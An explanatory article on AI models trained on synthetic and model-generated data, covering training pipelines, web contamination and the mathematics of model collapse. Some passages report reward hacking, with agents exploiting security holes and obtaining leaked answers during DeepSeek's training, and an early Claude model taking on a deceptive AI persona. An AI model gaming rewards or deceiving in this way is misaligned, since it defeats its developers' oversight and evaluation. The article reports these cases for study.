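# AI systems that train on their own output without human review, and whether the harm becomes harder to see

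## What does it mean for an AI system to train on its own output?

A large language model, the kind of AI system behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, learns from example texts. During training, a program adjusts the model's parameters, which are billions of internal numbers, until the model predicts those texts well. People wrote nearly all of the texts used to train early models. Developers now add large amounts of synthetic data, which is data that a model generates rather than data that people write or measure from the world. According to the *Arcee Trinity Large Technical Report* (2026), the company DatologyAI generated more than 8 trillion synthetic tokens (words or pieces of words) for pretraining, the first and longest stage of training. About 6.5 trillion of them came from models rephrasing web text.

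An AI system trains on its own output when a model produces data, some of the data is selected, and developers train the same model or a later one on that selection. This cycle is the training loop, and one pass through it, together with the resulting model, is a generation. The output is the system's "own" only in a loose sense, because the next model often belongs to another company. *What happens when generative AI models train recursively on each others' outputs?* (2025) reviewed published descriptions of large models and found the same datasets in use across versions and developers.

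Developers have good reasons to train AI systems on their own output. *It's All Training* (2026) presents a fully synthetic pretraining corpus generated from only 50,000 Wikipedia articles. A 600-million-parameter model trained on ordinary web data gave no valid answers until it had further training, and even then it trailed the same model trained on the synthetic corpus by double digits. So the concern is with flaws that enter the training loop and keep circulating without human review, rather than with synthetic data in general.

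### Produce, select, train, release

Google's translation model TranslateGemma went through a short version of the loop. Its developers gave source texts to Gemini 2.5 Flash, one of Google's general-purpose models, and collected 128 candidate translations of each. They kept the candidates that scored best on an automatic quality metric, then used Gemini 2.5 Flash again to filter out formatting problems and wrong translations. The *TranslateGemma Technical Report* (2026) sets a target of up to 10,000 finished examples for each pair of languages. If one candidate in 128 survives, producing a full set for one pair means rejecting about 1.27 million translations, and the procedure doesn't include a person reading the 10,000 that remain. The developers then trained the model on the selected translations and released it. Its output can now spread into web pages, company records and other developers'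 datasets, and may end up in a later round of training.

People used to work at each of these points. Writers and translators produced the examples, and paid annotators labelled them or ranked competing answers. Engineers looked through a dataset before training on it, and testers tried the model before anyone approved its release. Many of these people are still involved, but they now set rules for software that reads the records instead of reading the records themselves. *NeMo Data Designer* (Greco, Mulepati and colleagues, 2026) describes a tool from the chip company NVIDIA that works this way. The user generates a small preview, reads it, adjusts the instructions and repeats until satisfied. The tool then generates the full dataset from the same instructions, and programs and model judges check it. The user may also be an AI agent, a model that uses software tools to carry out tasks in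 many steps.

When people still read the finished data, they read little of it. *Nemotron 3 Ultra* (2026), the technical report on a large NVIDIA model, describes how the developers translated a set of safety examples into six languages. They translated each result back into English, compared it with the original, and discarded the 10 to 15 percent that had drifted furthest in meaning. Then they checked some of the highest- and lowest-scoring translations by hand. This is a sensible test of whether the filter works at all, but it gives little information about the borderline examples, where the filter is more likely to go wrong.

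Much depends on what selects the data. An external check is an acceptance test whose rule stays the same when the model changes, such as a compiler, a proof checker or a measurement. NVIDIA's developers used one to select programs for graphics chips. They threw out every candidate that failed to compile or computed wrong numbers, and kept the fastest of the rest. In a self-check, the model that produced the data, or a closely related model, runs the acceptance test, as when Gemini filters Gemini's translations. If the model gets an idiom wrong when it translates, it may well get it wrong again when it filters.

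### Three routes back into training

The most direct way for a model to train on AI output is for developers to generate the training data on purpose. The model that produces the data is the teacher, and the model that learns from it is the student. The teachers for *Nemotron 3 Ultra* included Chinese models from the DeepSeek, Qwen, GLM and MiniMax families and an open model from OpenAI. To make chat examples, NVIDIA's developers took opening prompts from public collections of conversations, sampled several replies from GLM-5, and used an NVIDIA judge model to pick the best. GLM-5 also played the user in the rest of the conversation. Later, *Nemotron 3 Ultra* itself became a source of teachers. The developers trained more than ten specialist models and distilled their skills into the student, then started new specialists from that student and distilled again before the model's release.

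Companies also use data of this kind from other companies. *EngGPT2* (2026) lists among its training data a synthetic dataset from NVIDIA, which NVIDIA had generated with DeepSeek and Qwen models. The licence terms of those two models bind anyone who distributes a model trained on the dataset. Those terms leave a record of where the data came from, but a mistake in one of the worked solutions would be passed on without any such record.

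Model text also gets back into training data by accident, through the web or stored records. The Chinese company DeepSeek said it had trained DeepSeek-V3's base model on plain web pages and e-books, with no synthetic data added. Stanford CRFM's *DeepSeek Transparency Report* quotes this statement, in which the company also said that some of those pages contained many answers written by OpenAI's models. Scientific American's *Secrets of DeepSeek AI Model Revealed in Landmark Paper* (2025) reported that the company's researchers made a similar admission to the referees of a later paper.

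DeepSeek has since tried to narrow this route. For *DeepSeek-V4* (2026), the developers removed mass-generated and templated web pages to lower the risk of model collapse, a progressive loss of accuracy or variety in models that train on earlier models' output (definitions vary). For *DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash* (2026), they filtered out model text "with limited information gain", such as the output of weaker models and poor machine translation, which they regard as a hidden form of duplication. Fluent text from a strong model does not obviously fit that description, and presumably much of it stays in.

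One accident of this kind visibly changed a model's behaviour. Anthropic (2025) reported, in the document it published with its model Claude Opus 4, that an early version sometimes took on the persona of a deceptive AI from the company's own earlier research. According to the passage that the programmer Simon Willison quotes, the likely cause was that the model had trained on transcripts the researchers had put online. To fix this, Anthropic added training data that paired prompts from the research paper with answers modelled on the behaviour of an older Claude that the transcripts had not influenced. By the account Willison reproduces, this largely but not completely removed the behaviour. Anthropic also began to put machine-readable marker strings into the transcripts it publishes, so that developers can leave them out of later training data.

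In the remaining route, the model learns from its own attempts and needs no stored text from elsewhere. In reinforcement learning, a model tries a task, a program or another model scores the attempt, and training makes high-scoring kinds of behaviour more likely. NVIDIA's model made sixteen attempts at each task in its main round of such training. DeepSeek also used models to write the tasks. *DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash* describes a procedure for programming tasks in which one agent picks a starting point in a software project and designs the exercise, another builds the working environment, several more attempt a solution, and an inspecting agent looks for errors and ways to cheat. If it finds any, a repair agent corrects the task and sends it back for inspection. Building good tasks traditionally took a lot of manual work, and the developers call the model's ability to do it "far from perfect".

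They also frequently saw reward hacking, behaviour that earns a high score in training without doing what the designers wanted. Some agents exploited recently published security holes or obtained leaked answers from a server that distributes software packages. In this route, a bad example can become training data without anyone reading it, because an attempt is used for training as soon as it has a score.

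### How much of the web is model text?

How much AI-written text enters training data by accident depends partly on how much of it is on the web. Bestvater, Smith and colleagues (2026), in *How Much of the Internet Is Written With AI?*, sampled 490,000 English-language pages from Common Crawl, a nonprofit archive of the public web, taking 10,000 pages from each of 49 crawls between January 2021 and July 2026. They scored each page from 0 (fully human) to 1 (fully AI) with Open Pangram, a detection model, and counted pages at 0.2 or above as showing signs of AI authorship or substantial AI editing. In July 2026, 10 percent of all pages met that threshold, as did 35 percent of pages with a publication date after the release of ChatGPT in November 2022.

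The detector flagged about 1 percent of .com pages from 2021 and 2022, when hardly any of them can have contained AI text. Pew Research Center, the American research organisation that carried out the study, interprets these as mostly human pages wrongly flagged. If the error rate has stayed the same, perhaps one in ten of the pages flagged in July 2026 is a false alarm, and such errors are far too few to explain the upward trend. The old pages cannot be used to measure how often the detector misses AI text. The researchers also compared Open Pangram with its maker's commercial detector on 62,370 pages, and the two agreed on 96 percent. Because most pages are human, two detectors would agree on most of them by chance. Cohen's kappa, which corrects for chance agreement, was 0.61 on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement. The study is therefore good evidence about totals but weaker evidence about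 whether any single page contains AI text.

The 35 percent figure is less certain than the 10 percent figure. Only 10 to 15 percent of pages in a crawl carry a publication date, so the 35 percent comes from at most about 1,500 pages in the July sample, and dated pages are not a random sample of the web. A separate study by Dolezal and colleagues, which used the Internet Archive, also found 35 percent for newly published websites, which makes the figure easier to believe.

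Neither number is the share of model text in any company's training data. Developers draw on the same archive. *Nemotron 3 Nano* (2025), for example, describes a dataset of 2.5 trillion new English tokens from Common Crawl, partly from three recent crawls. But developers filter what they take, which lowers the share of model text, and for this dataset they also had models rephrase and translate some of the pages, which raises it. The share also depends on the mix of sites. In early 2026 the detector flagged 9.4 percent of .com pages but only about 1 percent of .edu and .gov pages, which is hardly more than its error rate.

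### Visibility and persistence

Whether harm from the loop is hard to see is a separate question from whether it lasts, and answering each requires a measurable quantity. *In Quest of an Extensible Multi-Level Harm Taxonomy for Adversarial AI* (2026) lists delay, feedback loops and invisibility among the factors that shape how harms develop, but leaves analysis of those dynamics to future work.

The visibility of a harm is the chance of finding it with a specified amount of inspection. Suppose a flaw affects a fraction *p* of the records in a dataset, and a reviewer who reads an affected record recognises the flaw with probability *d*. If the reviewer reads *n* records at random, the chance of finding the flaw at least once is 1 − (1 − *pd*)ⁿ. If the flaw affects one record in a thousand and the reviewer always recognises it, they have about a 10 percent chance of finding it in 100 records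 and must read about 3,000 for a 95 percent chance. A reviewer who recognises the flaw only half the time must read about twice as many for the same chance. If *d* is zero because the flaw does not look like one, the reviewer will never find it, however many records they read. Calling a harm "invisible" therefore makes little sense without specifying who is looking and how much they have read.

Persistence is how long a harm survives before something removes it, measured in generations or in time. If each generation brings the same chance *r* of removal, the harm lasts 1/*r* generations on average, which is two if the chance is one half and twenty if it is one in twenty. To remove a harm, people usually have to find it and correct it in time for the next training run. A highly visible harm can therefore persist if nobody corrects it in time. A harm that nobody noticed may also disappear by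 luck, when developers replace the dataset that carried it.

### Flaws and the measured score

Developers track a model's prediction error during training, its results on standard tests and the reward its attempts earn, which together make up its measured score. A flaw can lower that score, leave it unchanged or raise it, and this effect gives a first guess at how long the flaw will persist. These three categories help organize the evidence on training loops, but they are not an established classification.

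Flaws that worsen a measured score tend to get corrected, sometimes even when nobody understands them. During the pretraining of *Nemotron 3 Ultra*, the training loss began to diverge. Loss measures how badly a model predicts text. Perplexity, which many experiments on training loops report, is the same quantity on another scale, and lower is better for both. Because of the divergence, the developers went back to an earlier saved copy, brought forward the planned reduction in the size of the training steps, and shortened the run to 20 trillion tokens. They looked for the cause but found no "smoking gun", and it is unknown whether the synthetic part of the data played any role.

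A flaw that doesn't change a model's score can persist because developers see no reason to fix it. This can easily happen with losses in the tail of a distribution, which contains rare cases such as uncommon diseases, words or groups of people. If a disease accounts for one test question in ten thousand, a model that forgets everything about it loses a hundredth of a percentage point. Errors in the training procedure can go unnoticed in the same way. According to Redwood Research's *Anthropic repeatedly accidentally trained against the CoT, demonstrating inadequate processes*, one technical error at Anthropic affected three models before the company noticed.

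Flaws that raise the score are worse, because training reinforces them. The clearest documented case is harmless. OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) describes how the company's models began mentioning goblins and gremlins in their metaphors. OpenAI had trained a "Nerdy" personality that users could select, and the reward for it favoured answers that mentioned these creatures. In 76.2 percent of the datasets the company audited, such answers scored higher than answers to the same problem that did not mention them. "Nerdy" produced only 2.5 percent of ChatGPT's responses but two thirds of the goblin mentions. During training, the habit also grew at nearly the same relative rate in answers without that personality. The model-written data that OpenAI later used to fine-tune GPT-5.5 contained many examples with goblins and gremlins, so the next generation could also pick up the habit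 from that data.

OpenAI contrasts its models' habit of using words like "goblin" with ordinary bugs, which show up as a falling test result or a jump in a training metric. A safety researcher who had seen a few goblins in the models' answers asked colleagues to include the word in a check of verbal tics, which found that its use had risen 175 percent after the launch of GPT-5.1. The habit was easy to see by counting the word but barely showed in the usual scores. OpenAI noticed it in November 2025 and later removed the reward that encouraged it and filtered the training data, but the habit persisted because GPT-5.5 had started training before anyone found the cause, and that model used the words more than GPT-5.4 had.

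A flaw's place in this ordering can change, because it depends on what developers choose to measure. If they added a test on rare diseases, for example, a model that had forgotten about those diseases would score lower. The ordering also leaves out consequences that reach developers by other means, such as complaints or lost customers. The broader term "unconstraining harm" takes these into account. It means harm that neither hinders nor limits the process that causes it, so nothing in the process works to reduce the harm.

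For example, a leaking fuel tank in a car harms the driver, who pays for the lost fuel and eventually has to stop, so the leak gets repaired. A broken silencer wakes the street every morning, but the car runs as well as before, so the driver can go on for years unless a neighbour complains or the car fails an inspection. The noise is an unconstraining harm because the driving causes it but isn't limited by it, even though everyone on the street can hear it. OpenAI's goblins were less unconstraining than they might have been, because users and employees found them odd and complained. If the habit had instead been giving a slightly wrong dose in answers about a rare disease, few of the people affected would have known there was anything to report.

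## Why does a model trained on its own output lose rare cases?

When one model generates the training data for the next, the next model learns only from what the first one happened to produce. Common things may appear in that data thousands of times, while a rare thing may appear once or not at all. The best-known account of what happens when this repeats over many generations is *AI models collapse when trained on recursively generated data* (Shumailov, Shumaylov et al., *Nature*, 2024), which traces model collapse to three sources of error.

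- **Finite samples.** A sample never matches the distribution it comes from exactly, and some things that the model could have produced will be missing from it. The paper's term is statistical approximation error. It is the main source of collapse, and it disappears as the sample grows towards infinity.
- **Limited model capacity.** A model may be too simple for its data. If someone fits a single bell curve to data with two separate humps, the curve puts a lot of probability in the valley between them, where there is little data. Without the other errors this happens only once, because the next generation fits a bell curve to data that really does come from a bell curve.
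- **Imperfect training.** Even with unlimited data and a large enough network, the training procedure can settle on the wrong probabilities, for example because of the objective it optimises.

These errors interact. Extra capacity can help a model match the true distribution, but it can also help the model reproduce the chance features of one sample. Finite samples alone are enough to cause collapse.

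### A rare category in a finite sample

Suppose a model writes about a rare disease in one record out of a thousand, and developers draw 1,000 records from it to train the next generation. Each record omits the disease with probability 0.999, so the whole sample omits it with probability 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 37 percent. If that happens and the next model learns the frequencies in its sample exactly, its probability of writing about the disease is zero. In a closed loop, where no data comes in from outside, later models that learn the same way will never write about the disease either.

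A category that survives the first draw can still be lost in the next. If the first sample contains one record about the disease, the chance of losing the disease in the following generation is again 37 percent. With two records, it is about 14 percent. Taking all possible record counts into account, the chance that the disease has disappeared is about 53 percent after two generations and about 84 percent after ten.

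This process isn't biased against rare categories. Riis (2026) proves in *Drift and selection in LLM text ecosystems* that the expected frequency of a rare word stays the same from one generation to the next. The word's higher average frequency in the loops where it survives offsets its disappearance from the others. In the disease example, about 16 percent of loops still produce the disease after ten generations, on average at about six times the correct frequency. Averaging over many independent loops would give the correct frequency, although hardly any single loop has it right.

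Biologists call this random loss genetic drift. It also explains why rare surnames can die out by chance in small villages. In *The evolution of sex for artificial intelligence*, Gilestro (2026) shows that a learner which copies the frequencies in its parent's output follows exactly the Wright–Fisher process, the standard model of drift in population genetics.

With many rare categories, some loss is practically certain. If a model covers 1,000 equally likely topics and developers draw 1,000 records, the sample misses about 368 topics on average. Word frequencies in real text are far less even and roughly follow a power law, in which the *i*-th most common item has a probability proportional to *i*^(−β). Dohmatob, Feng and colleagues (2024) calculate in *A Tale of Tails* that a sample of size *T* then covers roughly the *T*^(1/β) most common items. If β is 2, covering ten times as many items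 takes a hundred times as much data.

Real networks do not copy frequencies exactly. They usually leave a little probability for things they never saw in training, so a lost category can in principle reappear. Riis limits the claim of permanent loss to models that give unseen things no probability. When Gilestro repeatedly trained several kinds of network on their own output, two sequence generators spread probability onto unseen items and lost variety more slowly than drift predicts. An image generator instead concentrated on its most common outputs, and went from thirty distinct groups of handwritten digits to one within fifteen generations.

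Sampling noise can account very well for when a model trained on its own output first loses one of its possible states. In *First-Extinction Law for Resampling Processes*, Benati, Londei and colleagues (2025) derived a formula for this time using only the sample size and the starting probabilities. They tested it on a small neural network that learned to predict sequences with 30 states and then retrained on 100,000 of its own predictions at a time. Over 100 repetitions, the first state disappeared after 311 generations on average, and the spread of times closely matched the formula. This is good evidence for small networks on artificial data, but Benati and colleagues have not tested the formula on large language models.

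### A bell curve refitted to its own samples

The same noise also makes outputs vary less when they are numbers rather than categories. In a simple example, we draw *n* numbers from a Gaussian distribution (a bell curve) and fit a new Gaussian by maximum likelihood, choosing the mean and variance that make those numbers most probable. We then draw *n* numbers from the new Gaussian and repeat the process.

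The maximum-likelihood variance of *n* numbers is their average squared distance from their own mean. Because that mean comes from the same numbers, it lies closer to them than the true mean does, and the variance comes out too small. On average it is exactly 1 − 1/*n* times the true variance, so after *k* generations the expected variance is (1 − 1/*n*)ᵏ times the original. After 100 generations, about 37 percent remains if *n* is 100, and about 90 percent if *n* is 1,000.

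This shrinkage affects the tail far more than the middle. When the variance has fallen to 37 percent of its original value, values more than one original standard deviation from the mean are about three times rarer. Values more than three original standard deviations away used to occur about once in 370 draws and now occur about once in 1.4 million, assuming the mean has not moved.

The standard correction for bias in a variance estimate is to divide by *n* − 1 instead of *n*. *Improving Fairness and Mitigating MADness in Generative Models* (2024) finds that removing bias from estimates slows collapse. But it doesn't stop collapse, because Shumailov and colleagues prove that the variance still goes to zero with probability 1 when the corrected estimate is used.

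Variance shrinks in a typical loop even when the corrected estimate keeps the expected variance constant, because each generation multiplies the variance by a random factor. These factors average one, but their product tends to fall below one. For example, 1.5 and 0.5 average one, but applying both leaves only 0.75 of the variance. Over time, a few loops with very large variance keep the average up while nearly all the others shrink. For *n* = 100, the median loop retains about 36 percent of its variance after 100 generations with the correction. Without it, the median loop retains only about 13 percent, so the expected value of 37 percent overstates what a typical loop retains.

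### Early, late and total collapse

Shumailov and colleagues distinguish early model collapse, in which the model starts to lose information about the tail, from late model collapse, in which its distribution looks little like the original and often has much less variance. The Gaussian example goes through both stages, since values three standard deviations from the mean become almost impossible long before the bell curve has narrowed to a spike.

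*How Bad is Training on Synthetic Data?* (Seddik, Chen and colleagues, 2024) defines a stricter endpoint, total collapse, for a simple language model. It occurs if the model's next-token probabilities in one fixed context converge to a single token, which the model then produces every time. The paper measures how close a model is to this point by the chance that two independent draws from it agree. One minus this chance is a measure of diversity, and in a closed loop its expected value is multiplied by 1 − 1/*n* each generation, as in the Gaussian example. This happens because two draws from the new model trace back to the same training record with probability 1/*n*, in which case they must agree. Otherwise they are as likely to differ as two draws from the old model.

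Total collapse is therefore certain in a closed loop, and the chance that a particular token is the one left equals its original probability. The expected number of generations until collapse is at least of order *n* and at most of order *n*². For *n* = 100 and a starting diversity of 0.9, these bounds are about 90 and 8,900 generations. Simulations by Seddik and colleagues suggest that the true time grows roughly in proportion to *n*.

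*Rate of Model Collapse in Recursive Training* (Suresh, Thangaraj and Khandavally, 2024) concludes that a model trained on many samples takes a long time to forget, at least for simple distributions and nearly optimal estimates. The time it takes to lose a word is roughly proportional to the number of times the word occurred in the original corpus. A word that occurred λ times survives *k* generations with a probability of at least about 1 − e^(−λ/*k*), so a word with 100 occurrences has at least a 63 percent chance of lasting 100 generations. The formula from Benati and colleagues gives the same word even odds of lasting about 290 generations, or about 145 years with a new model every six months. For Gaussians, the time to collapse also grows in proportion to the sample size *n*.

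Almost every common word would survive ten generations of a closed loop, but rare knowledge is at greater risk. Its survival depends on how often the particular case occurs, and even a huge corpus may contain very few examples of it. Seddik and colleagues similarly note that a language has so many contexts that the number of samples for each one is fairly small. If only three texts in a corpus of trillions of words give the right dose for a rare disease, that information has about a 40 percent chance of surviving the ten generations.

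### The language-model experiment in Nature

To test whether language models behave like this, Shumailov and colleagues took OPT-125m, a 125-million-parameter model from Meta, and trained it further on wikitext2, a collection of Wikipedia articles. Then they split the corpus into blocks of 64 tokens and had the model continue each block for another 64, which produced an artificial dataset the same size as the original. The next generation trained on that dataset and produced another, and so on up to generation 9. They ran the experiment five times with different random seeds.

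When the models trained on no original data after the first round, perplexity on the real test text rose from 20 to 28. This is a clear loss, but OPT-125m had a perplexity of 115 before the researchers trained it on wikitext2, so the later generations had still learned much of the task. When the researchers kept a random 10 percent of the original data in each round, performance degraded only slightly. However, the models made five passes through the data in one version and ten in the other, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of the real data.

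The text itself deteriorated more visibly. Given a passage about medieval church towers, generation 0 continued with a muddled but relevant paragraph on architecture. Generation 5 listed languages, and generation 9 listed jackrabbits with tails of various colours. To test whether repetition was causing the collapse, the researchers penalised it during generation, but perplexity doubled compared with the original. Over the generations, the models produced more and more text to which the first model assigned a high probability. They also produced some sequences that the first model would never have generated, so errors were accumulating while variety shrank.

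The experiment showed in 2024 that the effect could occur in a language model. It is a poor guide to how fast a current model would degrade, partly because OPT-125m is tiny and partly because the researchers generated the text with beam search, which follows several candidate continuations at once and keeps the most probable one.

### Choosing likely or highly rated outputs

Choosing only the most likely outputs lowers the expected frequency of a rare case in every generation, and a larger sample does not prevent this. Sampling noise alone leaves the expected frequency unchanged.

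Most language models have a temperature setting, which controls how random their output is. At temperature *T*, the program raises each probability to the power 1/*T* and rescales the results so that they add up to one. At a temperature of 0.9, a category with probability 0.001 drops to about 0.00046, if all other output is treated as a single category. If each later model learns the previous model's output distribution perfectly and generates at the same temperature, the probability falls to about eight in a million after five generations. This is only a rough illustration, because in practice the setting applies to each token, not to whole topics. *Heat Death of Generative Models in Closed-Loop Learning* (Marchi, Soatto and colleagues, 2024) proved that any temperature other than 1 eventually ruins the model unless enough outside data comes in. Below 1, the output collapses to a small set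 of possibilities, and above 1 it becomes uniform over a large set. The proof covers loops that add new output to the dataset and keep the old data.

Other settings cut off the tail completely. In top-*k* sampling, the model chooses from only the *k* most likely tokens, and in nucleus sampling from only the most likely tokens that together reach a set probability, such as 95 percent. A token outside that limit is never chosen, however much text the model generates. Dohmatob and colleagues show that a model trained on such data improves up to a point and then stops, because more data of the same kind adds nothing new. They also tested this on small models trained to find the greatest common divisor of two numbers. Large divisors are rare, and a model trained on another model's answers failed to learn some that a model trained on correct data learned.

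*Machine-generated text detection prevents language model collapse* (Drayson, Yilmaz and Lampos, 2025) repeated the Nature design with two other small models to test how much the generation method matters. For SmolLM2, perplexity rose from 13.4 to 88.9 over nine generations with beam search, but only to 14.8 with plain sampling, which draws tokens at the probabilities the model assigns them. The results for GPT-2, an older model, were less clear-cut. Beam search was again much worse than plain sampling, but plain sampling did worse than methods that moderately trim the tail of unlikely tokens, and the final text bore little resemblance to human writing. A likely explanation is that a weak model's tail contains many errors as well as rare knowledge, so trimming it removes both.

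Selecting outputs by rating can have the same effect as a low temperature. TranslateGemma's developers kept the highest-scoring translations out of 128 candidates. *Self-Consuming Generative Models with Curated Data Provably Optimize Human Preferences* (Ferbach, Bertrand and colleagues, 2024) analyses a loop in which people choose their favourite of several outputs and the next model trains only on the chosen ones. If *r* is the score that people implicitly give an output, and they choose from a very large number of candidates, each generation multiplies the output's probability by e^*r* and then rescales. When one output scores 0.1 higher than another, its probability relative to the other's grows by about 10.5 percent per generation and about 150-fold over 50 generations. In the long run, only the outputs with the highest score remain.

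This process selects against rare cases if people rate them lower, and there is some evidence that people do. *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs* (2026) reports a finding by Zhang and colleagues that annotators tend to favour answers to which a base model assigns high probability, even when the alternatives are equally correct. Collecting more ratings doesn't remove this bias. People's tastes may also shift towards what they see most often. *Self-Consuming Generative Models with Co-Evolving Human Preferences* (Wei, Xie and colleagues, 2026) models this feedback mathematically and finds that, if all the training data consists of outputs that users picked, whichever option has an initial advantage eventually takes over.

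Selection doesn't have to favour typical outputs. In the simple text models that Riis analyses, selection rules that reward correctness, quality or novelty can preserve structure that would otherwise disappear. But selection can only keep outputs that the model produces, so it cannot restore a case that the model has stopped producing.

### Why the loss is hard to notice

A rare case contributes little to any average, and developers mostly look at averages. Suppose one token in a thousand in a test set belongs to a rare topic, and the model's probability for the right token in those cases falls to a thousandth of its earlier value. The average loss rises by 0.001 × ln 1,000, or about 0.007, which raises a perplexity of 20 to 20.14. A slight improvement on the other 999 tokens would cancel out the increase. If the probability fell to exactly zero, perplexity would become infinite and developers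 would notice, but neural networks leave a small probability even for things they haven't seen, so this doesn't happen.

Larger losses of variety can also look small on some measures. When Drayson and colleagues generated text from SmolLM2 at a temperature of 0.9, a score for the variety of its wording fell from 83 to 24 over nine generations, but the share of tokens the model predicted correctly fell only from 47.9 to 46.4 percent. The problem was visible in perplexity in this case, which rose from 13.4 to 23.7.

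Reading the training data doesn't help much either, because the reviewer has to notice records that are missing. They would have to read about 3,000 records before the absence of a one-in-a-thousand disease became suspicious, and would need to have that disease in mind. A program could count which categories survive, but Gilestro found that this count overstates how well a network is doing if it spreads probability onto unseen items, because such a network can keep every category while getting the proportions badly wrong.

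The remaining text may also read well. In the models that Riis studies, distinctive phrases disappear before individual words do, and the model uses shorter, more common combinations that are still fluent. Automatic filters may even favour this text. In the Nature experiment, the first model assigned many of the later outputs a higher probability than its own, so a filter that used that model to keep only likely text would have kept them.

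## When does the loop stay stable?

The losses in the previous section mostly come from loops in which each generation trains only on the output of the one before. Developers usually keep the books and web pages they already have and add new data, some of it from models. Whether errors keep growing depends largely on whether the older data is kept. Whether a loop counts as stable also depends on the definition, because its average error can hold steady while it loses rare cases.

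### Replacing old data or adding to it

*Is Model Collapse Inevitable?* (Gerstgrasser, Schaeffer and colleagues, 2024) compares two ways of running the loop. Under replacement, developers discard the old dataset and train the next model only on new output. Under accumulation, they keep the original data and add each generation's output to it.

They calculated the effect exactly for linear regression, which predicts a number by giving each of *d* inputs a weight and adding up the results. The original dataset has *T* records, in which the number to be predicted is the true weighted sum plus random noise of variance σ². The first model estimates the weights from these records and then generates *T* new values for the same inputs, with fresh noise. The next model estimates the weights again, and so on. The error is the expected squared difference between a model's predictions and the true weighted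 sums. If the inputs are independent and have variance 1, the first model's error is

E₁ = σ²*d* / (*T* − *d* − 1).

Under replacement, each generation starts from the previous estimate and adds an independent error of the same size. After *n* generations the error is *n* × E₁. Gerstgrasser and colleagues take this result from work by Dohmatob, Feng and Kempe.

Under accumulation, the newest batch makes up only 1/*n* of the data in generation *n*. Its values scatter around the current model's predictions, so on average they leave the estimate where it is, and only their noise moves it. The noise moves it 1/*n* as far as it would if the batch were the whole dataset. Because the error is a squared distance, the batch adds E₁/*n*², and the total is

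E₁ × (1 + 1/4 + 1/9 + … + 1/*n*²).

However many generations follow, this sum stays below π²/6, or about 1.645. The table gives the error as a multiple of E₁.

| Generation | Replacement | Replacement with a growing synthetic dataset | Accumulation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 2 | 2 | 1.50 | 1.25 |
| 3 | 3 | 1.83 | 1.36 |
| 5 | 5 | 2.28 | 1.46 |
| 10 | 10 | 2.93 | 1.55 |
| 100 | 100 | 5.19 | 1.63 |
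| Long run | no limit | no limit | 1.645 |

The middle column shows that a larger dataset isn't enough by itself. The dataset is as large as under accumulation, but all of it comes from the latest model, and the error still grows without limit, roughly as the logarithm of *n*. Growing the dataset faster can keep the error bounded. *A Probabilistic Perspective on Model Collapse* (2025) analyses samples that grow slightly faster than in proportion to the generation number. In the regression example, a dataset that grows with the square of the generation number keeps the error below the same 1.645, but the hundredth generation then needs 10,000 times as many records as the first.

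Accumulating data limits new errors but does not repair old ones. In this example, the original data never leave the dataset, but the first model's error still stays at full size in every later model because each new batch starts from an estimate that already contains it.

Gerstgrasser and colleagues also trained small language models (9 million to 125 million parameters) on TinyStories, a collection of simple children's stories. Replacing the original stories with model output raised the test loss for every model, while adding the output to the originals kept it level or lowered it. GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 had written the original stories, so keeping them helped even though they were synthetic too.

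The results for images were less reassuring. When the researchers trained image generators on photographs of faces, the error rose even under accumulation, though much more slowly than under replacement. The generated faces still varied in major features such as gender, but glasses and accessories seemed to disappear. So keeping the original data in the dataset doesn't ensure that a model still produces the less common features.

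Accumulation does not prevent collapse for every kind of model either. In *When Models Don't Collapse*, Barzilai and Shamir (2025) proved that, under standard assumptions, accumulation can prevent collapse in models fitted by maximum likelihood, even as the real share of the data shrinks towards zero. They also constructed cases that violate some of these assumptions, in which collapse happens arbitrarily quickly even though the original data remain in the training set.

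### When more data stops helping

A much more pessimistic result appeared the same year. Dohmatob, Feng and colleagues (2024), in *Strong Model Collapse*, found that even a 1 percent share of synthetic data can stop larger datasets from improving a model. They also started with linear regression, but they assumed that the synthetic records follow a slightly wrong rule. If *n* is the total number of records, *p* the synthetic share and *c*² the average squared gap between the wrong rule's predictions and the right ones, the error is approximately

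σ²*d*/*n* + *p*²*c*².

More data shrinks the first term, which comes from noise, but not the second, because the model learns a blend of the two rules. Its weights are off by a fraction *p* of the gap between the two rules, which gives *p*² after squaring. The error therefore cannot fall below *p*²*c*² unless the synthetic share falls or the synthetic data improve.

This floor can be very low. If σ² and *c*² are both 1 and the synthetic share is 1 percent, the floor is 0.0001, and the noise term falls to that level only at 10,000 records per input. At a share of 10 percent, the floor is 0.01, and the noise term reaches it at 100 records per input. So the 1 percent result is correct, but it is little help in predicting whether a developer with a given amount of data would notice any effect.

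The two papers disagree less than their titles suggest. Gerstgrasser and colleagues ask whether the error keeps growing over the generations, and Dohmatob and colleagues ask whether a larger dataset still reduces it. Accumulation keeps the error bounded, but the added synthetic data doesn't reduce it. After ten generations the dataset is ten times its original size, and the nine synthetic batches have raised the error from E₁ to 1.55 × E₁. Ten times as much real data would have cut it to about a tenth of E₁, provided *T* is much larger than *d*, so the error is about 15 times what real data would have given.

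The assumption that *c*² stays fixed fits a developer who keeps adding data from one unchanging teacher. If the teachers improve, or a reliable checker removes wrong records, *c*² falls, which lowers the floor.

To test whether the theory applies to language models, Dohmatob and colleagues trained GPT-2 models on children's stories from a dataset mixed with stories that another GPT-2 model had generated from the same prompts. Even moderate amounts of generated stories slowed the improvement that came with more data. Based on the theory, the researchers expected an eventual plateau, but the training runs showed only the slowdown.

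They also analysed a loop that mixes a constant share of real data into every generation. After enough rounds, larger datasets reduce the error again. In their experiments, however, the resulting model was less accurate than one trained only on the real part of the mix.

### Eight meanings of collapse

Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2025), in *Position: Model Collapse Does Not Mean What You Think*, read 28 papers on model collapse and found eight definitions, some of which conflict.

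- **Error on real data:** it rises sharply, it rises at all, or it grows without limit.
- **Shape of the distribution:** its variance shrinks towards zero, whole groups of outputs vanish or merge, the tail disappears, or the model produces things that the real distribution does not contain.
- **Value of more data:** the error falls more slowly with extra data than it would if all the data were real.

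Researchers can therefore look at the same graph and disagree about whether it shows collapse. In an experiment by Alemohammad and colleagues, an image generator's error doubled by the fifth generation and then levelled off. They called this collapse because the error had risen, while Gerstgrasser and colleagues thought it showed that accumulation prevents collapse, because the error had stopped rising.

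A simple loop can meet several definitions of collapse for different reasons. Repeatedly refitting a bell curve to its own samples shrinks its variance towards zero, while its expected distance from the original grows without limit. The distance grows because the mean drifts at random, not because the tails disappear.

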